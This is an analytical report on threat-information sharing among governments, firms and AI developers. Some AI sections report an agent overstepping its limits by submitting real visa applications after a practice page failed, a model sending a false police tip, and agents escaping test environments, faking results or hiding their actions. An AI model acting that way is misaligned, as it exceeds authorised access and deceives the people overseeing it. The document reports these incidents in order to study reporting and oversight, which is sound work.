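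A firm can receive classified warnings if it has an employee with a security clearance. The Department of Homeland Security had 1,991 active clearances for people in the private sector in 2024, including 396 granted that year. That is fewer than one for each of the 3,000 operators eligible for the Energy Department's program. Officials at the cybersecurity agency called the number sufficient, but 13 of the 21 organizations in GAO's review named classified or sensitive information as a barrier. Transport officials told GAO that only companies with cleared staff could attend some classified briefings. A background investigation can take months, which is too long for a firm that needs a warning this week. An executive who hears a classified warning also may not be allowed to pass it to the uncleared engineer who would have to act on it.

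Privacy rules can have a similar effect. Intelligence reports usually hide the names of American companies as well as American citizens. The Transportation Security Administration told GAO that it had trouble getting the names of transport companies that classified reports described as targets. Without the name, the agency can know that someone is attacking a pipeline operator but be unable to warn that operator.

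Declassifying more would help, but the classified material may be less valuable than firms think. In 2023 the cybersecurity agency shared 2,315 classified indicators with a small number of infrastructure companies. It closed the program that December and shared none in 2024, because it had decided that the results didn't justify the expense and staff time. But the program had only about 15 participants in late 2022, so it may have failed because so few companies could receive the indicators.

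### Two lapses

Congress set CISA 2015 to expire after ten years. Its protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), which takes the dates from the cybersecurity agency's guidance. During the lapses, the law still covered information firms had shared earlier, but they shared anything new at their own risk. The lapses look like a natural experiment on whether the protections matter.

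Sharing continued. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat information. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations that were about to start or expand sharing.

Six weeks is too short a time to show that the law was never very important. Members of an alliance like Daniel's already had contracts with one another and years of shared habits, and they had good reason to expect Congress to restore the protections. One Senate bill would have made the protections retroactive. Lawsuits are also slow to arrive, so a firm that took the risk in October 2025 may not know for years whether it was a mistake. The lapses show what established partners do when they expect a brief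 gap, and the result might be quite different if the law disappeared for good.

Signs of damage would be just as hard to interpret. The longer lapse coincided with a partial government shutdown. Daniel says the cybersecurity agency has been sending fewer alerts, but he attributes this to budget and staff cuts. Many of the people warning of harm are also campaigning to renew the law. And when a firm decides not to report an intrusion, there is no record of that decision. A better test would be to follow the same firms week by week before, during and after the lapse, and compare them with similar firms in a country where the law hadn't changed.

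### The dispute in the Senate

Hardly anyone in Congress argues that firms should share less. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long-term renewal because he wants it to ban federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to the cybersecurity agency's past work on online content. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the agency with the law. Two of the renewal bills would rename the law.

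Paul's position has prevailed over a broad coalition. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the Trump administration's cyber officials want a simple renewal, as do 35 business groups that wrote to congressional leaders on November 1, 2026. The groups argued that AI systems now find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders can keep up only if they share information quickly. The House included a ten-year extension in its annual defense bill, but the Senate's version has none. Congress has kept the law in force through a series of short extensions, and the current one expires on December 11, 2026.

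The dispute may change in January, when Paul will lose the chair because Democrats won both chambers in November (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*). Peters is retiring, but Maggie Hassan, the next most senior Democrat on the committee, co-sponsored his bill for a ten-year extension.

Even a ten-year extension would leave some legal doubts if the law's text stayed the same. Daniel believes the existing definitions could cover much of what firms need to share about AI, but he would like Congress to add new ones. He gives the example of distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model's abilities by training another model on its answers. He therefore prefers a medium-term renewal that gives lawmakers time to revise the law. Meanwhile, AI companies have set up their own arrangement.

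As well as facing uncertainty over CISA 2015, companies lost another legal protection in March 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). CIPAC let companies and agencies hold joint meetings without following the federal rules that open most advisory committees to the public, so executives could discuss weaknesses in a power grid without publishing the minutes. Officials have since proposed a successor, ANCHOR (the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience). CISA 2015 can't easily replace CIPAC, because it covers indicators and defensive measures, while a planning meeting may also cover staffing, spare parts and what to do if two utilities fail at once.

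### How much does any of it achieve?

The auditors' findings are strong evidence that the system achieves little. AIS has lost most of its participants, and the cybersecurity agency told GAO that it received very few voluntary incident reports. In 2004 GAO found that sharing centers struggled with trust, money and other barriers, and in 2023 it heard much the same complaints. The government has spent years building channels for sharing without finding out whether they prevent attacks. People whose job is to share threat information barely noticed when the law lapsed.

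Some of this criticism is about AIS rather than the law as a whole. CISA 2015 also protects firms that share information directly with each other or through an ISAC, and the AIS figures don't count those exchanges. A phone call between two security chiefs who trust each other may be more useful than a large volume of automated indicators. The small number of AIS participants also understates the program's reach, because some of them are ISACs that can pass warnings on to their members.

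In some cases, pooling information also clearly produced something that no single victim had. The FBI received several reports of criminals diverting payments from healthcare payment processors, noticed a pattern and warned the whole industry. In December 2021, when attackers began to exploit Log4Shell, a flaw in software used in a vast number of products, a joint center run by the cybersecurity agency collected indicators from companies and distributed them the same month. In 2022, the FBI infiltrated the Hive ransomware group and offered victims the keys to unlock their files, but that success came mainly from an investigation, so it is weak evidence that voluntary sharing works.

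In other cases, warnings have been slow. The cybersecurity agency helped a defense contractor deal with an intrusion between November 2021 and January 2022, but did not publish an advisory about the attackers' methods until October 2022. Nine months is a very long delay for a warning, though the advisory may still have helped someone, because attackers change their methods less often than their addresses.

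If voluntary sharing is too slow or too rare, Congress can make it compulsory. A law passed in 2022 will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The rule to implement it missed its October 2025 deadline and has been under review at the White House since October 1, 2026, Bureaucracy Times reports. Operators would no longer be able to choose to stay silent, but reporting would still take work. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) summarises a discussion among seven industry representatives, one of whom already had to report incidents to a regulator within an hour and expected to file again under the new rule. Another asked, "Do I focus on compliance, or do I focus on securing my infrastructure?"

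The 72-hour reporting deadline is also too slow against some attackers. An intruder who moves to a new firm every six hours would have attacked 13 by the time the first victim's report was due, and the cybersecurity agency would still have to read the report, remove the victim's name and warn other firms.

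## Rival AI companies sharing threats

The companies that build the most advanced AI models have their own arrangement for sharing threat information, outside the ISACs. There are only a handful of these companies, and they compete hard for the same customers and engineers. With so few targets, even a short delay in sharing a warning could expose all of them.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

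Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share threat information with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that make a model unsafe or insecure. One example is a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.
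- *Threats* are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Members can share indicators, methods of attack and the names of suspects.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. Suppose Anthropic's researchers find one and pass it to OpenAI. OpenAI's engineers can try it on their own models, train those models to refuse it and watch for users who attempt it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from May 2026, lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, which rules out using the information to build a better product. Anthropic would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI had kept to those uses, since an engineer who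 has seen how a rival's safeguards work can't forget it.

The Forum has published little about how a report gets from one company to another. In early trials, the Forum helped notify researchers at other firms about jailbreaks Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. It hasn't explained whether reports now go through its staff or directly between security teams, or how long they take to arrive.

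According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had exchanged information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to write guidance and test questions for requests in biology and computer security that could serve either research or an attack. The May brief adds that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but neither document describes any of these improvements.

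Outsiders therefore can't check how many reports members have sent, how quickly they arrived or whether they stopped an attack. They also can't tell whether one company supplies almost everything, as one platform did for the government's automated service in 2024, or whether members withhold their worst problems. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish the number of reports, the typical delay in warning members and the share of reports that led to a fix, none of which would help anyone attack a model.

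### Why copying brought rivals together

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation attacks. A copier can carry out such an attack without breaking into anything, by using ordinary accounts to ask a very large number of questions. Using the answers to copy a model does violate the companies' terms of service.

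American AI companies had been complaining about copying by Chinese rivals for more than a year. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, traces the complaints to January 2025, when OpenAI and Microsoft accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying from ChatGPT. In February 2026 OpenAI repeated the accusation in a letter to a congressional committee, and Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation. The Frontier Model Forum issued a brief on distillation that same month, according to the list in its *Publications*.

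The Forum's members had already shared jailbreaks by then, but this is the clearest case of competitors joining forces against a particular adversary. They had unusually good reasons to cooperate. Suppose a Chinese company has copied from Anthropic's model and now tries to copy from Google's. If it succeeds, its cheap new model will take $10 million of sales from each of the three American companies. A warning from Anthropic cuts the chance of that from 50 to 10 percent. The warning is therefore worth 0.4 × $10 million, or $4 million, to Anthropic itself, far more than the $0.5 million it might cost to send. By contrast, the first victim in the earlier example with ten firms gained nothing by warning the others.

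The figures are invented, but they illustrate a real difference. A cheap copy of Google's model can take customers from Anthropic as well as from Google, whereas a burglary at one house doesn't make the neighbours any poorer. Reputation also matters less here, because a company that complains of copying implies that its model is worth stealing, and none of the companies in the group has to admit a mistake.

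This is only weak evidence that the same companies would cooperate against a rogue AI. They were protecting their sales, though a copied model might also lack the original's safeguards. The accused Chinese companies compete with one another, so they weren't a unified adversary. Neither the Forum nor the companies sharing information have shown how much copying the exchange has prevented.

### Antitrust law and customer data

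The evidence of copying is largely customer data showing which accounts asked what, how often and how they paid. Competition authorities tend to worry when rivals exchange such data. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break antitrust law, but FDD explains that they made an exception for information that reveals business details or affects prices. An account's usage records might do both.

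CISA 2015 contains an antitrust exemption, but it is unclear how far its definitions cover distillation. A copier who pays for an account and asks ordinary questions looks more like a customer breaking a contract than an intruder. FDD wants Congress to amend the law to explicitly cover AI companies, and suggests that the two agencies update their 2014 advice.

Until that happens, a careful lawyer might let a company share the fingerprint of a malicious file but not a list of suspicious accounts. The companies could reduce the risk by sharing only what they need to recognise a copier and by keeping that information from their sales staff. The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements comply with antitrust law and protect intellectual property, but it hasn't published the agreement's terms.

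### When a company's own model is at fault

A company whose own model misbehaves has much less reason to tell anyone. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. In one, Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic reported the episode to the government.

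The reaction gave other companies little encouragement to disclose their own incidents. The incident prompted the first action of the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told developers to disclose such incidents immediately. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

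In the other case, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but most of it passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Legal protection for companies that come forward would have done little to shorten the delay, though better monitoring of the model might have helped.

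Anthropic's disclosures show that fear of embarrassment doesn't always keep a company silent. But the affected parties were a federal department and a police force, either of which might have traced the submissions to Anthropic without its help. When a model misbehaves entirely inside its developer's computers, there may be no outsider who could discover it.

A good report of such a failure is also risky for the company that writes it. It should explain what went wrong, when the company found out and which safeguards failed, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. The report may reveal trade secrets too. If a model learned to cheat because of how its developer rewarded it in training, a useful warning to rivals has to describe that training. Customers may move to a competitor that had the same problem but did not disclose it.

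Relations with the government also make companies cautious about sharing. On June 12, 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over a jailbreak that the company considered narrow. Anthropic restored access 18 days later, on June 30. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues that the episode left little trust between the two sides, and that they need a regular channel instead of inventing rules in each crisis. Other developers may have concluded that evidence of a jailbreak can lead the government to force a company's best products off the market.

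The task force has begun to consider incentives for reporting as well as demands. At its November 12 meeting, members discussed standards for developers' incident reports and ways for operators of banks, power grids and emergency services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to a Reuters account relayed in EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. That request wouldn't stop private lawsuits, and one of the task force's three subcommittees deals with law enforcement.

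### What companies must report, and to whom

Some reports are already compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, and the visa applications would probably not have qualified. It includes deaths or injuries that follow from the theft of a model or from loss of control over one, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

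The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. According to a review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, the code requires a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. The reports must cover the chain of events and the root cause. In the same review, whose latest entries date from October 2025, the institute found no public information on frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

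Under these laws, governments learn of incidents, but rivals get little warning. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish an anonymized summary of incidents, but only once a year. A competitor whose model has the same fault would hear sooner only if an official chose to pass the news on or the company that reported the incident shared it through the Forum.

The Forum keeps information sharing between members separate from reporting to regulators. In slides for a May 2026 workshop, also titled *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it states that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting." Its brief argues that companies would tell other members less about problems if doing so could trigger a duty to tell a regulator. That seems right, but the separation means that all six companies could know of a dangerous pattern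 while no government did.

In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency published voluntary guidance meant to fill part of the gap. It covers what they call control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's controls. Hoefer explains that an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies also invite reports of near-misses, which can reveal a weakness before it does harm.

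### The AI-ISAC and its competitors

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, a hub for sharing information about AI threats. The plan assigned it jointly to the Department of Homeland Security, the National Cyber Director's office and a Commerce Department center that works on AI standards, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. Half a year later, Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described its status as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the centers that already exist.

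In July 2026 the White House set up another group, in which AI developers and essential services share information about software flaws that AI systems have found (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). A month later an Nvidia-backed alliance announced plans for its own exchange of AI findings (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026). With the Forum and the October reporting channels, a developer that discovers something alarming now has several possible places to report it, and may be as unsure as the payments company about which to choose.

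An AI-ISAC could still help by admitting developers outside the Forum and passing warnings from the government to the companies. Hersman notes that much of what the government knows about hostile states' attempts to misuse AI remains classified, so companies have to design safeguards without it. A larger membership would also create more places where a secret could leak.

### Is voluntary sharing enough?

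The argument for leaving threat sharing to the companies is that they understand the problems best and speak more freely when no regulator is listening. The Forum's brief warns that broad reporting duties could bury important reports under trivial ones, and that short deadlines lead to reports written before anyone knows the cause. It doesn't reject compulsory reporting, but calls for precise definitions and a separate voluntary channel for lesser events. The industry may also take on more of the work itself. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating a joint standards body. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force's chair may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation.

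In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments, faking results or trying to hide what they had done. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, these researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

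For METR's report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily supplied their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information, so companies can cooperate quite extensively without being legally required to. But a company that is free to refuse access can do so when the findings would be most damaging. Without access, an outsider can't tell whether a company has had no serious incidents or has missed or hidden them.

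Voluntary sharing is probably adequate for jailbreaks and copying, because a company that warns others can expect something in return. The case for relying on it is much weaker when a company would have to report its own failures. Serious incidents could be subject to compulsory reporting, with a voluntary channel for near-misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) considers this combination, drawing on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. Independent investigation would make the reports more believable, but METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Other companies would need a short warning first, even if it covered only what the model had done, with the reasons to follow later.

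### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, organised by French president Emmanuel Macron. Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), supports rapid alert systems and timely sharing of information about serious cyber and AI control incidents, including between governments and between AI companies. The signatories recognised the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help," but they did not create a channel for the alerts or the sharing.

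The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and was still open to new endorsements when published. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary took part in the talks. Amazon is on neither list, so of the Forum's six members only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak.

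Because of China's absence, American companies can't use the Forum to warn Chinese developers of a threat, although they now have a channel for warning one another about those developers. If an American company's model escaped and began copying itself onto computers in China, Chinese companies and officials would be among the first who needed to know.

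## Sharing intelligence with allies and with adversaries

Governments have passed warnings to one another for much longer than AI companies have, sometimes even to governments they were trying to weaken. They have many of the same reasons as companies to withhold information, but they worry much more about their sources. An intelligence report can expose the person or device that supplied it, and the government may then lose that source.

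### What a report can give away

Suppose Britain has an informant in a terrorist group who reports that the group will bomb a railway station in another country on Friday. Only four members know the plan. If Britain warns that country and its police seal off the station on Thursday night, the group's leaders will know that one of the four talked.

Suppose sharing a warning with another country has a one in five chance of exposing Britain's informant, who would otherwise provide ten more warnings of similar value. By sharing it, Britain loses two future warnings on average. Britain has a selfish reason to share the warning only if the group it concerns also threatens Britain or if Britain expects something in return.

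Britain also loses control of what it shares. The other country might leak the report, trade it to a third government or use it in an operation that Britain opposes. Walsh describes how both sides can cheat in *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*. A sender can invent intelligence, exaggerate how good its sources are, or withhold a report that might lead the receiver to a policy the sender dislikes. A receiver can pass a report on deliberately, or may employ a spy who does. The sender can't track what another government does with its report, and the receiver seldom learns enough about the source to check the report. Even a state that catches its partner cheating may have to keep quiet, because a public complaint would reveal the secret.

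Intelligence services use several rules to limit these risks. Under *need-to-know*, even officials with a security clearance may see a report only if their work requires it. Under *originator control*, if the CIA gives Britain a report, Britain must get the CIA's permission before sharing it with France. The CIA can then share with less fear, but each further transfer needs another approval, and the CIA may not know that the French police have the missing information.

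A service can also write a *sanitised version*, which leaves out details that might identify the source. "A man who attended Tuesday's meeting told us" becomes "we have information that". More people can safely read the sanitised version, but they have less reason to believe it. Before September 2001, only a handful of top American officials received the president's daily intelligence brief. A broader group got a second brief, which usually contained less in order to protect sources. Its readers included the attorney general, the director of the FBI and the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, according to *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the official report on the September 11 attacks.

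### The Five Eyes

The United States and Britain broke German and Japanese codes together during the Second World War. On March 5, 1946, they signed a secret agreement, now known as UKUSA, to keep sharing the foreign communications they intercepted. Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand joined in 1956, according to the US National Security Agency. The group became known as the Five Eyes.

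Most intelligence services share a report only when they see a reason to. The UKUSA partners promised to share "without request and as a matter of routine," as quoted in Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*. A November 1945 draft, NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), lets either side hold back intercepts or decoded messages only if the other agrees. Either may withhold a codebreaking method without the other's agreement, but must tell the other and describe the method well enough to convey its significance, so each partner would know roughly what it wasn't getting.

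The draft also applied originator control to the partnership as a whole. Each side needed the other's consent to work with a third country on intercepts, to give shared intelligence to a third country, or to give it to anyone who would exploit it commercially.

The partners divided the world between them. The United States couldn't intercept much Soviet traffic from home, but Britain had listening stations in places such as Cyprus, Oman and Hong Kong. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Five Eyes*, David Gioe, Michael Goodman and David Schaefer argue that the members now depend on each other so heavily that separating would seriously damage them all. According to The National Interest's *After 75 Years, the Five Eyes Intelligence Alliance Remains a Mystery*, GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, has direct access to NSA computers, and officials who read the resulting reports seldom know which country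 produced them.

This division of labour makes free riding easier to spot than among firms, because a partner that stops supplying reports on its own region leaves a gap. Edward Travis, who negotiated for Britain in 1945, expected that "any withholding would be obvious".

Another explanation, from Walsh, is that one partner was in charge. When two states specialise, each gains more from sharing but suffers more if the other cheats. He argues that they may then accept a hierarchy, in which the stronger state makes the main decisions and monitors the weaker one, and provides money or protection in return. This makes sense when both the gains from sharing and the damage from cheating are large, and the stronger state has the resources to supervise the weaker one.

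His clearest example is West Germany. After the war, a group of former German army intelligence officers under Reinhard Gehlen knew far more about Soviet forces than the Americans did. The Americans needed this knowledge but feared that some of Gehlen's staff were open to blackmail over their Nazi past or were already working for Moscow. The CIA therefore financed the group, set its intelligence requirements, attached its own officers to every department and insisted on knowing who worked there. This arrangement lasted until shortly after West Germany joined NATO in 1955.

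The arrangement shows that close supervision can let partners who don't trust each other share intelligence, but it didn't keep the secrets safe. Heinz Felfe, a Soviet spy, joined Gehlen's group in 1951, rose to lead its work against Soviet espionage and avoided arrest until 1961.

Walsh also finds hierarchy in the partnership with Britain, though less of it, because the Americans trusted the British more. He was writing before the two governments published the agreement in 2010. The 1945 draft contains the common security rules he expected, but it gives both sides almost identical rights and lets either leave by giving notice. Britain had one advantage, because the Americans had to go through London to deal with any British dominion except Canada. The American advantage came from paying a much larger share of the joint costs, which the draft doesn't mention.

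The partnership even survived the discovery of Soviet spies in the British government. American officials knew that the Soviets had spies in Washington too. Because much of the two countries' intelligence overlapped, the Soviets may not have learned much from Britain that they hadn't already learned from America.

Sharing intelligence is harder in larger groups. If each country had an independent 2 percent chance of leaking a given secret in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 percent among the Five Eyes and 42 percent among the 27 members of the European Union. Walsh observes that EU members feared their partners would withhold intelligence or pass it on, and had built few ways to check whether they did. The Five Eyes can share intelligence routinely partly because they exclude almost all other countries, so they are a poor model for a defence that needs dozens of states.

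### When allies hold back

Political disputes have interrupted intelligence sharing even among the Five Eyes. In 1973, Henry Kissinger demanded that the United States suspend exchanges with Britain over British policy in Europe and the Middle East. In the 1980s, the United States limited the intelligence it gave New Zealand after New Zealand refused port visits by nuclear-powered and nuclear-capable ships. Gioe, Goodman and Schaefer attribute the alliance's survival partly to officials who found ways around such disputes.

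Ukraine had no such partnership to rely on in March 2025. Five days after a televised quarrel between President Trump and President Zelensky, the CIA's director confirmed that the United States had paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. Ukraine had used American intelligence to choose targets and to get early warning of missile attacks. Press reports said that Washington had also told its allies not to pass American intelligence to Kyiv. If so, originator control allowed the United States to block the American intelligence that Ukraine could get through other countries, as well as what it received directly.

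The United States agreed to resume sharing on March 11, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Russian troops advanced quickly in Russia's Kursk region during the pause, but they had already been gaining ground there, so it is hard to say how much the missing intelligence mattered. The threat from Russia had not lessened that week, and the United States had withheld intelligence to pressure Ukraine.

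In November 2025, CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence with the United States about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considered American strikes on them illegal and didn't want to be complicit. The US Coast Guard had long used British intelligence to stop such boats and arrest their crews, but in September the American military began destroying the boats and killing the people on board. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called CNN's report false. If the report was true, a common interest in stopping drug smuggling wasn't enough to keep Britain sharing once the two governments disagreed about what to do with the smugglers. Britain reportedly withheld only this kind of intelligence, which fits Walsh's advice to share on topics where the partners' interests agree.

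In 2026 some American allies have been trying to depend less on Washington. Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes a trend toward greater autonomy in intelligence. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, has been looking for new partners to reduce Britain's reliance on American data, according to Intelligence Online's *Blaise Metreweli, prospectrice éperdue d'alliances de renseignement face à l'instabilité américaine* (2026). Greater autonomy helps protect allies against another suspension, but countries that collect the same intelligence separately lose much of what they saved by dividing the work.

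### What the CIA and the FBI knew before September 11

The CIA and the FBI had formal advantages that allies lack. They served the same president, wanted to stop the same terrorists and had staff working in each other's offices, but they failed to combine what they knew about Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, two of the men who hijacked the plane that hit the Pentagon on September 11, 2001.

The CIA had tracked Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000 and knew he had an American visa. In March 2000 it received a cable reporting that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Several people in its Osama bin Laden unit opened the cable, but nobody acted on it. The officer who had handled the case had moved on to other work. The CIA didn't tell the FBI about the visa or put either man on the watchlist that border officials used.

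The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, identified four occasions in 2001 when the agencies might have picked up the trail again.

In January, a source who worked for both the CIA and the FBI identified a man in a photograph from the Kuala Lumpur meeting as Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing of an American warship, the USS *Cole*. This linked Mihdhar to a known terrorist. But the source spoke almost no English, and the CIA officer at the interviews usually didn't translate for the FBI agent because they had so little time. The CIA recorded the identification in internal reports that the FBI didn't receive. The Commission describes the officer and the agent as friends and presents the episode as a lapse in sharing information that happened despite goodwill.

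In May, a CIA official working at the FBI, whom the Commission calls "John", went back through the old cables with a colleague. They saw that Mihdhar had a visa and that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. But "John" was thinking about an attack in Southeast Asia, and he didn't ask whether either man was in the United States.

On June 11, analysts from both agencies met the FBI agents in New York who were investigating the *Cole* bombing. An FBI analyst, "Jane", showed the agents photographs from Kuala Lumpur, and the agents asked why the photographs had been taken. She had read NSA reports that linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility, but under the restrictions on those reports she couldn't tell criminal investigators without permission from a Justice Department office. A CIA analyst, "Dave", knew about the visa and Hazmi's flight. Nobody asked him, and he later said he wasn't authorised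 to answer FBI questions about CIA information. "Jane" assumed he would have spoken up if he had known anything useful. Two days later, Mihdhar got a new visa, and on July 4 he flew to New York.

In late August, an FBI analyst working at the CIA found the March 2000 cable and saw at once what it meant. Both men went onto the watchlist on August 24, about 17 months after the cable arrived. "Jane" asked the New York office to look for Mihdhar, but she marked the request "routine", which gave the office 30 days. One of the *Cole* investigators wanted to join the search, but she told him he couldn't because of "the wall", the rules that separated intelligence work from criminal cases. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die". She had misunderstood the rules, and the NSA had cleared its information for criminal investigators. The search went to a single agent who had never handled a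 counterterrorism lead, and he asked the Los Angeles office for help on September 11.

The Commission thinks that if agents had started searching earlier, on August 23, they might have found the two men, who were using their real names, but would have needed luck as well as skill.

Competition between the agencies explains little of this. Most of the people involved were willing to help, but they didn't know what they had, didn't know who needed it, or thought that a rule stopped them from sharing it. The need-to-know rule works badly in such cases because it requires someone to know in advance who will need a report. Taking orders from the same president didn't help either, since the president can't order an analyst to pass on a cable that neither of them realises is important.

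Al Qaeda also had imperfect control over its own men. Mihdhar left the United States in June 2000, and Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who ran the plot, saw this as a mistake that could ruin the whole plan, because Mihdhar would have to enter the country again. The plot still succeeded because the defenders didn't exploit the mistake.

### The reforms and the price of wider access

The Commission found that officials could be prosecuted or disciplined for sharing too much, but not for sharing too little. It wanted to replace need-to-know with "need-to-share". Under its proposal, an agency would first write each report in the most shareable form that still made sense, and keep the details about sources separate. Agencies could search one another's databases, and an analyst who needed more could ask for it. The system would record who had looked at what (9/11 Commission).

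According to the Center for Public Integrity, a 2004 law created a director of national intelligence to coordinate the agencies, set up the National Counterterrorism Center, and required steps to make sharing easier.

Wider access also made much larger leaks possible. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave the website WikiLeaks about 250,000 State Department cables, most of which had little to do with her job. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, took tens of thousands of top-secret British documents without entering a British building, because the American and British systems were so closely connected. In 2023 investigators traced leaked documents about the war in Ukraine to Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard.

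The reforms were not the only cause of this. GCHQ and the NSA had been close for decades, and a technician needs broad access to keep a network running, regardless of the rules for analysts. The Commission had also asked for records of who read what. Better monitoring might have caught some of the leakers early, but an office that lets ten thousand people search its reports still has to trust every one of them.

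The reforms also depend on agencies continuing to cooperate. Banco and Landay (2026) reported in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that sharing inside the American government had slowed and at times stopped. After a feud with the office of the director of national intelligence, the CIA stopped co-writing the assessments that combine the views of all 18 intelligence agencies. In late 2025, the FBI withheld some intelligence from the National Counterterrorism Center for several weeks because it thought the center was exceeding its authority. The director's office briefly stopped sending reports to Congress after accusing lawmakers of leaks.

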